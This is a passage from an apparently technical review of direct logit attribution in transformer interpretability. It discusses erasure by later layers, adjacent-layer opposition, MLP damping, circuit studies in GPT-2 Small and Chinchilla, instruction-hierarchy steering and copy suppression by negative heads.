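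Elhage and colleagues had speculated that models remove a component's output to free up space, since a transformer's heads and neurons together have far more dimensions than the residual stream they communicate through. The experiments on GELU-4L show that the removal happens, but they don't show why.

Janiak and colleagues separately measured how much of L0H2's attribution disappears, because this can't be inferred from the removal of 90.7 percent of its 512-dimensional output vector. At every position in 30 training samples, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and computed L0H2's contribution to the difference between their logits. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. They found this part by subtracting the heads' output with that connection blocked from their normal output.

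The two sets of attributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613. On average, then, the six heads cancel about 61 percent of L0H2's attribution, so the attribution is about two and a half times as large as what is left. We can't correct an individual attribution by this factor, because the line accounts for only about half of the variance in the six heads' contributions.

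### Four prompts chosen to mislead

Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens that L0H2 appeared to promote, meaning tokens whose unembedding directions align with its output. For each one, they wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top token | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | " bottom" | " top" | 1.07 |
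| "I went to university at Michigan" | " State" | " University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition that breaks off after "def" | " __" | " get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | " Church" | " church" | 0.94 |

L0H2 had a substantial attribution on all four prompts. Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with each of 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and its attribution barely changed. The heads with the highest attribution on each prompt reacted very differently to the same replacement, as one would expect of heads that use the prompt. The researchers concluded that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions.

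The replacement test shows that L0H2 ignores the prompt, but not that later layers erase its output. A constant push toward " bottom" over " top" would still be a real part of the logit difference if it reached the output. A head could also depend closely on the prompt and still have its output erased two layers later. Replacing its input would then change its attribution a great deal, and we might wrongly take this as confirmation of the attribution. The evidence for erasure is the blocked-connection test, which Janiak and colleagues ran on ordinary training text.

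L0H2 has both properties, and they may be related. An attention head reads a weighted average over positions, so it can cancel a vector at the current position only if the positions it attends to contain something similar. This condition is easier to meet when the vector hardly depends on the text.

The two problems need different remedies. If we measured L0H2 relative to its average output, its contribution on these prompts would nearly vanish, even if we knew nothing about the erasing heads. Averaging over prompts with different correct answers works for the same reason. Neither method would reveal that later heads had erased a write that varies with the prompt. Activation patching, which Janiak and colleagues also recommend, can reveal this because it lets later components respond to the change.

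The study covers one head in one small model, and the four tokens were chosen because they aligned with that head. It therefore shows that attribution can mislead in this way, but not how often it does.

### Adjacent layers that write against each other

Much larger models show signs of erasure. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that neurons which detect a particular token in Meta's OPT models also suppress that token. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model suppresses "school" and "schools" more than any other tokens. The residual stream starts as a representation of the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next one, so removing the current token's embedding would make sense.

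In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it reads, using Llama 3.1 70B on ten math word problems. After the first few layers, the similarity was mostly negative until about the middle of the model, where it abruptly turned positive. They interpret this as a change from erasing information to strengthening it. They also warn that a layer may erase one thing and write another, and the cosine doesn't show the new material. A negative cosine also doesn't identify which earlier writes the layer is canceling, because the stream is the sum of all of them.

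Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, measured the cosine similarity between the combined attention and MLP outputs of every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of adjacent layers pointed in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, with most pairs between −0.3 and −0.15 and the lowest at −0.4. The outputs of layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

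A cosine of −0.2 is large in magnitude for a 4,096-dimensional space, where the cosine between random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Real layer outputs are less spread out than random vectors, so Patrawala and colleagues also measured the cosine between adjacent layers' outputs at different tokens and found a standard deviation of 0.033. By that measure, even a cosine of −0.1 is about three standard deviations below zero.

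The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent pattern 5 percent of the way through pretraining. By 21 percent, the pattern had appeared in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread. The opposition also varies by token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had an average of 12.4 adjacent pairs with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability".

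Patrawala and colleagues tested whether a layer responds to the one before it by rescaling the earlier layer's output in the later layer's input. The later layer's output opposed the earlier layer's output roughly in proportion to the rescaling. When they removed the earlier output entirely, the later layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the removed vector.

They then asked whether the next layer shrinks the whole write or only parts of it, using the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of its output changes with each entry of its input. The symmetric part of this matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue. If we push the input slightly along a direction with eigenvalue −1, the layer's output changes by an equal and opposite amount along that direction, which cancels the push. An eigenvalue of 0 leaves the push unchanged, and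 an eigenvalue of 0.5 makes it 50% larger.

Patrawala and colleagues looked at the fifty directions that held the most of the previous layer's write. The eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5 where adjacent layers opposed each other, and near 0 where they didn't. These directions account for only a little over 15 percent of the write, so we can't infer that the next layer reverses most of it.

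They suggest an explanation for the pattern but did not test it. Each layer may add several candidate features, and the next may remove the ones that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

### Rejection or damping

In *Closed Gates Leak*, Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) removed the previous layer's write from a layer's input, reran the layer, and measured how much its output changed along the direction of that write. They call this change damping. The layer also writes some amount along the same direction when the previous write is absent, and the net result is the difference between that amount and the damping. The table gives these amounts as fractions of the previous write's length, leaving out each layer's average output and five dimensions that are large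 at every token.

| Model | Written along the direction anyway | Damping | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.257 | 0.502 | −0.245 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.204 | 0.393 | −0.189 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.152 | 0.289 | −0.137 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.162 | 0.201 | −0.039 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.156 | 0.157 | −0.001 |

The cosine between adjacent layers reflects the net column, while the damping column measures erasure, which is the response to a write. Damping is larger than net opposition in all these models. TinyLlama's layers show no net opposition, but each still cancels about 16 percent of the previous layer's write.

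If the next layer were rejecting unsuitable content, it should damp a meaningless vector much less than a real write. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by replacing real writes with random vectors of the same length. In the six models with the strongest opposition, damping at the rate measured for these vectors would have preserved 55 to 70 percent of the cancellation. The rate for random vectors with the same statistics as the previous layer's writes would have preserved 88 to 102 percent. In seven models, they compared the parts of a write that raised the model's loss with the parts that lowered it. The next MLP damped both at nearly the same rate, although the test reliably detected an artificial rejector that they added as a check.

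The result is less clear in models where the opposition is weak. In three such models, random vectors preserved only 40 to 50 percent of the cancellation. This met one of the conditions Dam and Gopalakrishnan had set in advance for refuting their claim that most of the cancellation is generic. They attribute the low figure to the small net effect, since even a small difference in damping is a large share of it. In the same three models, the layer damped random vectors with the statistics of real writes more than it damped the real writes, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer rejects the real writes.

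They also repeated the Jacobian analysis on Patrawala and colleagues' model and text. In the fifty directions that held the largest share of what the layer wrote at a token, 37 percent of the eigenvalues were below −0.75. When the directions were chosen using what the layer wrote at a different token, 41 percent were, so the cluster near −1 is not a response to what the layer wrote at the original token.

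Most of the damping comes from the design of the MLP. In recent models, each neuron multiplies a number it computes from the stream by a second number, its gate. When the gate is closed, the usual activation functions make it slightly negative rather than zero. Many neurons write in roughly the direction they read, so with its gate closed, such a neuron subtracts a small multiple of what it reads. Thousands of them together shrink whatever is in the stream. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the closed gates in one MLP of Llama-3.2-1B to exactly zero, the damping fell from 0.497 to −0.032 and the cosine between the adjacent layers rose from −0.222 to 0.032. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) likewise reports that most neurons write against the direction that activated them, and that few of these writes show in the logits.

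### From overlap to logits

These whole-vector measurements don't give the error in an attribution. Suppose 1 percent of a write's squared length lies along the direction w used for the attribution. A later layer could cancel the entire attribution with a projection ratio of only −0.01, or leave it unchanged with a ratio of −0.2. Such small shares are realistic. Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined the tokens that a layer's write promoted most but that the model finally ranked below 100th. The unembedding directions of these tokens held between 0.7 and 2.9 percent of the write's squared length.

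They also measured damping along unembedding directions in three models. The MLPs damped the directions of tokens that didn't fit the context slightly more than those of tokens that did, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.14. This is mildly reassuring, because if later layers shrink everything by a similar fraction, attributions for heads in the same layer are all too large by a similar factor and their ranking stays the same. Comparisons between layers are less reliable, because an early head's output passes through many more MLPs than a late head's. Selective erasure like that in GELU-4L could also change the ranking within a layer.

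Many of the largest attributions belong to late components, which have few layers after them. In the 36-layer Qwen model that Gao and Gao studied, attention in the last six layers supplied nearly all of the logit difference. Those layers come well after the first two thirds of the model, where adjacent layers oppose each other most. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later layers' outputs much less than skipping one in the first half. A large attribution for an early component, such as L0H2, deserves much more suspicion.

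Much of the work on attribution used GPT-2, where Patrawala and colleagues found no net opposition. Their result therefore gives no reason to discount those attributions by 20 percent or any other figure. But erasure can occur without net opposition, as it does in TinyLlama. Dam and Gopalakrishnan also found damping in GPT-2, which comes from active neurons whose output vectors oppose the directions they read. An average over whole layers could also miss individual attention heads that suppress particular tokens.

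To measure the error for a particular write, we need to know how each later component's attribution changes when that write is missing. Janiak and colleagues calculated this for six heads and one connection. The changes across all later components add up to the indirect effect of zero ablation, so fully accounting for what survives in a normal run requires the same intervention as an ablation experiment. Rushing and Nanda use erasure by MLP layers to explain part of the recovery after an ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the write in the clean run.

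## Circuit studies that checked attribution by patching

Following one component's output through every later layer takes a lot of work, so researchers usually check an attribution by patching the component and measuring the change in the prediction. The result depends on which later components can respond to the patch and whether the patched component also influences the answer through other heads.

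### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads in GPT-2 Small that act directly on the logits in the indirect object task. They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names. They held the other heads fixed but recomputed the later MLP layers.

Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero) greatly reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 greatly increased it, so these two heads normally reduce the difference.

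Wang and colleagues called the first three "name mover heads". On average, these heads put 59 percent of their attention on the right name. Since their projections onto a name grow with their attention to it, the patching and projection results agree about their role. However, the published plots compare the projection with attention, not with the size of the patching effect, so they don't show how accurate each head's attribution is.

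The patch was also a slightly stricter test than the direct effect defined earlier, because the later MLP layers could respond. If those layers had erased what a name mover wrote, patching that head would have changed little. Later attention heads could not respond to the patch. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers and let later heads respond, backup heads compensated for most of the loss.

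A head might write toward "Mary" for a reason specific to these sentences, so they also tested whether the name movers' weights copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, which gives what the head would write if it attended only to that name. They then applied the final normalization and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was in the top five in more than 95 percent of 1,000 samples for all three name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Normalizing one head's output by itself gives the wrong scale, but this matters little because the test uses only the order of the tokens.

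Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but write in the direction opposite to the names they attend to. With the sign of their weights reversed, they passed the copying test 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative heads keep the model from assigning high probability to wrong answers.

### The heads that choose which name to copy

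The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so something else must direct them to "Mary" and away from "John". Wang and colleagues looked for it by patching each earlier head's output only where it enters the name movers' queries. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 stood out. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these four the S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject.

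These heads write at the last token, so they could have had a large direct effect, but they didn't stand out in the first experiment. They have a positive direct effect after the removal of the name movers, so their direct effect is probably small rather than zero.

The four S-inhibition heads have a very large total effect. They pass on two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered prompts, then running the rest of the model with these replacements. The table gives the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

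| Signal about the repeated name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing both signals changes the logit difference by 6.71, and the model then prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The name movers still copy the name they attend to, but they now attend to "John". All six results are close to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position is 1 or −1 and name is 1, 0 or −1. The average error is 7 percent of the normal logit difference.

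The larger of the two signals encodes a position, so there is no reason to expect it to point along any name's unembedding direction. The other signal identifies "John", but in a form that the name movers' queries can use, which need not be a form that directly changes the logit of "John". Direct logit attribution measures only direct changes to the logit, so it attributes the answer to the name movers and almost nothing to the heads that determined which answer they gave.

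The heads that supply the position signal write at the second "John", so their direct attribution is exactly zero. But when Wang and colleagues patched them with outputs carrying an altered position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position produced less than 8 percent of the S-inhibition drop.

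If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, as this part of the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. The model then favored the wrong name, "John", in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent on the original prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the errors. A list of attributions for the original prompt would have given no reason to expect them.

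### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, compared each component's direct and total effects in a model about 600 times larger, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers with 64 heads each. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions from six subjects in which it does well. Each prompt ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be A, B, C or D. They wanted to know how the model gets from the right answer's text to its letter.

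For every head and MLP layer, they projected the output at the last token onto the four letters' unembedding directions, with the scale frozen. They then subtracted the average of the four values from the correct letter's value. This difference leaves out any general preference for the four letters over the rest of the vocabulary, which suited their question of how the model chooses among the four. Over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80 percent of the total positive contribution.

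They then patched the 45 components one at a time. In a run on one question, they replaced a component's output with its output on another question and measured how much this raised the logit of the second question's correct letter. Later components could still change in response. They wrote that the total effect "seems to track the direct only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) had a small direct effect and a very large total effect.

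### What L24 H18 does

The explanation for L24 H18 is much like the one for the S-inhibition heads. The most important heads that write the answer are what Lieberum and colleagues call "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the right option's letter and copy it to the output. L40 H62, the head with the largest direct effect, is one of them. For it to attend to the right letter, its query must identify the right option, and each letter's key must indicate which option that letter labels.

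L24 H18 helps supply the query. It attends from the last token to the end of the right answer's text and moves information from there to the last token. When Lieberum and colleagues patched its output only where it enters the correct letter heads, those heads' attention shifted toward the letter that was right in the other question. No other component had as strong and consistent an effect on their attention.

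The keys and queries seem to represent something like "the Nth item in a list". A three-dimensional version of them worked as well as the full one on ordinary questions. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, patching with the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the model's performance, measured by loss. The mechanism is therefore partly general and partly specific to the usual four letters.

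Lieberum and colleagues patched L24 H18 individually only because its direct effect was just large enough to put it among the 45. They would not have individually patched a head with an equally large total effect but no direct effect.

### Why the two largest effects shrank

Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the fall in the top two. They suggested that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, but did not investigate this. They also mentioned the frozen scale and unintended effects of mixing activations from two prompts as possible causes. The scale is an unlikely cause, because they found that patching any one component changes it only slightly.

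The patch and the attribution also use different baselines, but this should make the patching effect larger. Suppose a component adds 0.3 to the correct letter's logit and −0.1 to each of the others, relative to the four-letter average, so its attribution is 0.3. If we insert its output from a question where C is correct into one where A is correct, its contribution to C rises from −0.1 to 0.3, a change of 0.4. If later components didn't respond, the total effect would be a third larger than the attribution. A much smaller total effect therefore suggests that later components offset the change, through erasure, backup or both.

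The averages also hide large differences between prompts. Across 1,024 prompts, some components had a median total effect of about zero but a substantial effect on particular questions. When B was the right answer, almost all 45 components had a negative total effect, which Lieberum and colleagues could not explain. They had recommended keeping only components with both a large direct effect and a large total effect, to exclude any whose output later layers cancel, but they decided not to apply that filter because of these results.

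Patching all 45 components together worked much better, recovering most of the model's accuracy and loss on the second question's answer. But this is limited evidence for the individual attributions, because the patch fixed the outputs of most of the components that write strongly to the answer, so they couldn't respond to one another. The total effect should then be close to the sum of the direct effects, even if later components would offset many of the single patches.

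### Conflicting instructions

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* uses attribution to choose which attention heads to edit. In heads where the user's instruction contributes more than the system's to the first token, it multiplies the value vectors of the system's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. The edits greatly increase obedience, but the better test of attribution is whether editing other heads works equally well. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four versions of the benchmark. An output counts as repetitive if, roughly, the same five-word sequence occurs more than twice.

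| Heads edited | Obeys the system instruction | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6–10.8% | |
| Chosen by attribution | 79.2–85.6% | 0.02% |
| All heads | 80.6–86.3% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6–69.2% | 0.35% |
| Only those that attribution rejected | 5.4–16.2% | 0.38% |
| Chosen by gradient | 78.9–86.2% | 0.02% |

The fifth row is the best evidence for the attribution. Editing the rejected heads had almost no benefit, so attribution separated the heads where this edit works from those where it doesn't. Selecting heads by attribution also avoided most of the repetition caused by editing every head. But editing a random half of the heads gave most of the improvement, so the selection matters less than the fifth row alone suggests.

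The gradient method scores a head by how a small change in its output would affect the prediction, including through later layers. It performed about as well as attribution, and the paper concludes that the two find essentially the same heads. But editing all heads performed equally well too, so equal performance doesn't establish this. The result suggests that including indirect paths made little practical difference for this task.

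The steering results don't confirm the sizes of the attributions. If a and b are the contributions of the system's and the user's instructions through a head, the edit should change the first token's logit by 2.5a − 0.75b, with attention held fixed. The method selects a head whenever b exceeds a by more than a small margin, but the edit lowers the logit only if a is less than 0.3b. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, for example, the edit should raise the logit by 0.5, which favors the token the model was already going to produce. The result is clearer when a is negative and b is positive, because both parts of the edit then lower the logit. Zeng found that the two instructions' contributions had opposite signs in 26 percent of system–user conflicts.

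The edits also stay in place while the model generates the rest of its answer, and they affect unselected heads that share value vectors with selected ones. The benchmark checks the whole answer, whereas the attribution concerns only its first token. Steering therefore supports using attribution to choose heads for this edit, but it doesn't test the predicted change in the logit.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that attribution is better than patching for finding the heads that resolve a conflict. It studies prompts in which some worked examples are corrupted. Some heads detect the resulting conflict, and others later resolve it. Patching a detecting head with its output from an uncorrupted prompt removes the conflict, so the head seems to help resolve it, which the paper calls a false positive.

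By that standard, the S-inhibition heads are also false positives. The standard is reasonable for finding the heads that write the answer, but not for finding those that determine it. Path patching can separate the two roles while still intervening on the model, as it did in GPT-2 Small and Chinchilla.

### Ablating heads chosen by attribution

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) report a more favorable result in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave a 410-million-parameter Pythia model sequences of 200 Bs and Cs, followed by 50 As and a request to answer "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how the difference between the two words' logits changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and calculated how much each head's projection changed between the same two conditions. Using the change in projection removes anything a head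 writes regardless of the count.

They kept the 192 heads with the largest changes, out of 384, and narrowed these down by ablation and patching. When the Bs came first, zeroing a single head at the last token removed 91 percent of the effect, compared with 2 percent for random heads in the same layer. When the Cs came first, zeroing twelve heads removed only 66 percent. They also tested eight heads, chosen with similar yes/no prompts, on ordinary language. The task was to choose which of two claims more reports supported. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

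Attribution played only a modest part in this success, since it ruled out half the heads and choosing among the rest required interventions. Li and colleagues also prove that the effect of an ablation differs from the sum of the heads' attributions by at most a bound on everything the attributions leave out. They point out that nothing about the residual stream guarantees that this bound is small, so we have to measure it.

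*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* selected heads by attribution alone, with mixed results. The researchers hid one relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question whose answer required understanding that sentence. They scored each head by its contribution to the answer's logit from the relevant sentence, minus its contribution from an equal length of other text. In Qwen3-8B, they ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads by replacing their query vectors with averages. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.401 to 0.000, but the model could still recall facts and do arithmetic. Ablating random heads instead made little difference.

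The same study found much weaker support for the ranking of individual heads. Only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B were among the top ten according to activation patching, and only three in Gemma-3-12B. The paper therefore recommends treating the selected heads as collectively important. The projection also didn't always improve on a simpler score that used only attention weights. The simpler score found less damaging sets of heads in three models and about equally damaging sets in two, but it found a more damaging set in Gemma-3-27B. Ablating its top 20 heads there lowered the overlap to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the heads chosen by projection.

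In another experiment, ablating the heads with the most negative scores hardly changed retrieval. The paper describes these heads as raising the answer's logit mainly from irrelevant text and concludes that a large contribution alone doesn't make a head important. But a head that lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the relevant sentence would also get a very negative score. Removing such a head should help the model or do nothing, so the experiment may not have tested heads that contribute to the answer.

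### A different method with the same name

Some papers that report on "direct logit attribution" did not use the projection method. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points. They replaced one component's output at a time, reran the model and recorded the change in the logit, which this report calls a total effect. From these measurements, they concluded that direct logit attribution mainly picks up correlations and is of limited use for finding circuits.

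Van Breda and Acar examined the model's encoder, which processes the data points. A separate decoder then generates the formula one symbol at a time. The encoder's output can reach the logits only through the decoder, so every encoder component has zero direct effect, and direct logit attribution would not have applied.

The researchers found a problem with ranking components by single patches. They replaced all the encoder's components with averages and restored them one at a time, starting with those whose individual replacement had changed the logit of the sine function most. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model recovered only after they had restored nearly all the components. A search that evaluated whole sets of components found a set of 57 that was enough for the model to recover.

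This can happen when a later component needs an earlier one's signal to work. Both then rank high, but restoring only one has no effect while the rest of the model is still missing.

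## Negative heads and copy suppression

A search that keeps only the largest positive attributions misses components that work against the answer. GPT-2 Small has two prominent ones in the name task, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the right name. A search based on ablation will also miss them if it keeps only components whose removal hurts performance, because removing these two can improve the model's preference for the right name, as *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) points out. Without the negative components, the contributions don't sum to the model's logit difference. If the positive contributions sum to 5.0 and the logit difference is 3.5, the negative contributions must sum to −1.5.

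*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) defines negative heads as attention heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. Their existence is puzzling, since training rewards a model for raising the probability of the right answer.

On another task, the same two heads look helpful. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) studied prompts that state a falsehood and then begin to repeat it, such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favored the true answer over the false one more strongly than any other heads, and ablating both cut the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. Both heads attend mainly to the false word, which makes it less likely that they recall facts, even though these results alone might suggest it.

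### What head 10.7 does in ordinary text

McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and found an explanation that covers both tasks. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
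3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more probable.

They call this copy suppression. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. "Mary" is the correct answer, so the head makes the prediction worse, though not enough to change the model's top prediction. In the prompt about Australia, the head helps because the copied word it suppresses is wrong.

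To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's effect on the output with its average and looked for the completions where this increased the loss most. They sampled from the top 5 percent, which account for half of the head's benefit across the dataset. They counted a completion as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

- one of the ten tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at the head's input had already appeared in the text
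- that token was one of the two to which the head attended most
- it was also one of the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most

Eighty percent of the sampled completions met all three criteria. In one, after the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", the head suppresses a second "Adobe", and the actual next word is "passwords".

This sample contains only cases where the head helps a lot. Over the whole dataset, head 10.7 harms almost as many completions as it helps. Most heads in the last three layers, not just negative ones, have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. A negative contribution on one task is therefore weak evidence that a head is negative in general.

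### Why attribution worked here

McDougall and colleagues also separated the paths by which head 10.7 affects the loss, and found that most of the effect goes directly from the head to the logits. Direct logit attribution measures this path, so it captures most of what the head does. It would miss most of the effect of a head like L24 H18 in Chinchilla, which acts mainly through other heads.

Up to half of 10.7's indirect effect passes through 11.10. That head also suppresses copying, so it suppresses a token less once 10.7 has lowered that token's logit. When the researchers blocked 10.7's indirect paths but left its connection to 11.10 intact, the loss rose only about half as much as when they blocked that connection as well.

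### Evidence from the weights

A head's behavior on selected examples could have several explanations, so McDougall and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in its weights. They began with what the head writes when it attends to a single token. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

Here W_E is the embedding matrix, MLP₀ the first MLP layer, W_OV the product of the head's value and output matrices, and W_U the unembedding matrix. The result is a table with about 50,000 rows and columns. Each column lists the changes to all logits when the head attends to one token, ignoring the scale. They passed the embedding through the first MLP layer because later parts of GPT-2 Small seem to use that layer's output to identify tokens. Deleting the original embedding just after this layer slightly lowered the model's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

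If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token's own entry should be among the most negative in its column. It was among the ten most negative for 84.70 percent of tokens. The least suppressed tokens were mostly function words, such as "of", "that" and "the".

The result was similar on real text. When the head put more than 10 percent of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24 percent of cases. The head often suppressed a closely related token even more. After attending to "prisons", for example, it might lower "prison" most. The similarity of the two words' unembedding directions partly explains this, but McDougall and colleagues think the head suppresses related words more than that similarity alone would explain.

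The other half of the mechanism determines where the head attends. To imitate a residual stream that strongly predicts a token, the researchers used the token's unembedding direction as the head's query input and compared the resulting query with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. The predicted token's own key scored highest for 95.72 percent of tokens.

Because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a head that only looks for copies of the current token might pass this test too. So McDougall and colleagues repeated it with the first MLP layer's output for each token on both sides. The matches became much weaker for head 10.7 but stronger for head 3.0, which does look for duplicates. Head 10.7 therefore seems to look for the token the model is predicting rather than the token at the current position.

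### An ablation that keeps only the mechanism

These tests show that the head can suppress copying. To measure how much of its behavior is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does and checked how much the model's predictions changed.

They restricted the head in two ways. First, they projected the vector that the head writes from each token onto that token's unembedding direction, and kept the result only if it was negative. For "love", this leaves only the part that lowers the logit of "love". Second, they kept the vectors only from the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the logit lens ranked as most likely to come next, and replaced the rest with averages.

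They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the ablation. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. The share of the head's effect that the mechanism retains is

1 − (average D with only the mechanism kept) / (average D with the head's whole direct effect averaged out)

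For instance, if averaging out the head moved the predictions by 0.100 on average, a share of 76.9 percent would mean that keeping only copy suppression moved them by 0.023. The percentage doesn't measure how often the head suppresses copying, and it excludes the head's indirect effects.

| Restriction | Measure | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|
| Both | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Only on what the head writes | KL divergence | 81.1% |
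| Only on which tokens it reads | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both | Absolute change in loss | 45% |

Most of the lost effect comes from restricting what the head writes. For example, this restriction removes any extra suppression of "prison" when the head attends to "prisons".

The last two rows show how much the figure depends on the measure. An ablation that makes some predictions better and others worse may appear to preserve the head's effect when measured by net change in loss, because the changes can cancel. By absolute change, which avoids this problem, the mechanism retains less than half of the effect. McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many completions where the head isn't very useful. In the percentile of completions with the largest KL divergence, where the head matters most, the mechanism retained 88.1 percent.

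Under these ablations, many other heads in the last three layers also retained over 50 percent, although none did as well as 10.7. The 76.9 percent is still good evidence for copy suppression, but we should compare it with an ordinary head's score rather than zero.

### What the head's query responds to

The restriction on reading is fairly lenient. In a 400-token text, it keeps 20 candidates and uses the head's real attention weights for them. It therefore tests whether the head reads predicted tokens, but doesn't explain how much attention each one receives.

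McDougall and colleagues also tried to calculate the head's attention. For each earlier token, they computed the attention score using only the part of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction. This version kept just 25 percent of the head's effect, even though they did not restrict the head's output. It missed many proper nouns in particular. The real head gave most of its attention to a capitalized word about nine times as often as the simplified one.

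They then added the directions of related words and fitted a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, which raised the figure to 61 percent on held-out text. That is a large improvement, but it required fitting about 100,000 numbers. Among 6,000 completions, 57 still had a KL divergence of at least 0.1, and in 39 of these the head had attended most to a capitalized word. The researchers think the calculation usually fails because it leaves out a prediction that the head should suppress, not because the head is doing something else.

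The same gap appears in the sentences about names. McDougall and colleagues split the output of the layer 9 name movers into a part along the right name's unembedding direction and a part perpendicular to it. Increasing the first part made the negative heads attend more to the right name, as the theory predicts. But the perpendicular part contributed slightly more to how much 10.7 attended to the right name over the wrong one, and the researchers don't know what it represents. Direct logit attribution for the name movers misses this contribution because it measures only the part of their output along the unembedding directions. A name mover's attribution alone is therefore not enough to predict how strongly 10.7 will oppose it.

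### The same behavior under other names

If negative name movers are suppressing copies, they should depend on the heads that do the copying. McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' output with the output those heads produce on prompts with three unrelated names, but only where it enters the negative heads. Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 then attended about equally to the two names, with average attention differences of 0.08 and 0.0006. Ablating the name movers therefore leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, which accounts for 39 percent of the later heads' compensation in this task.

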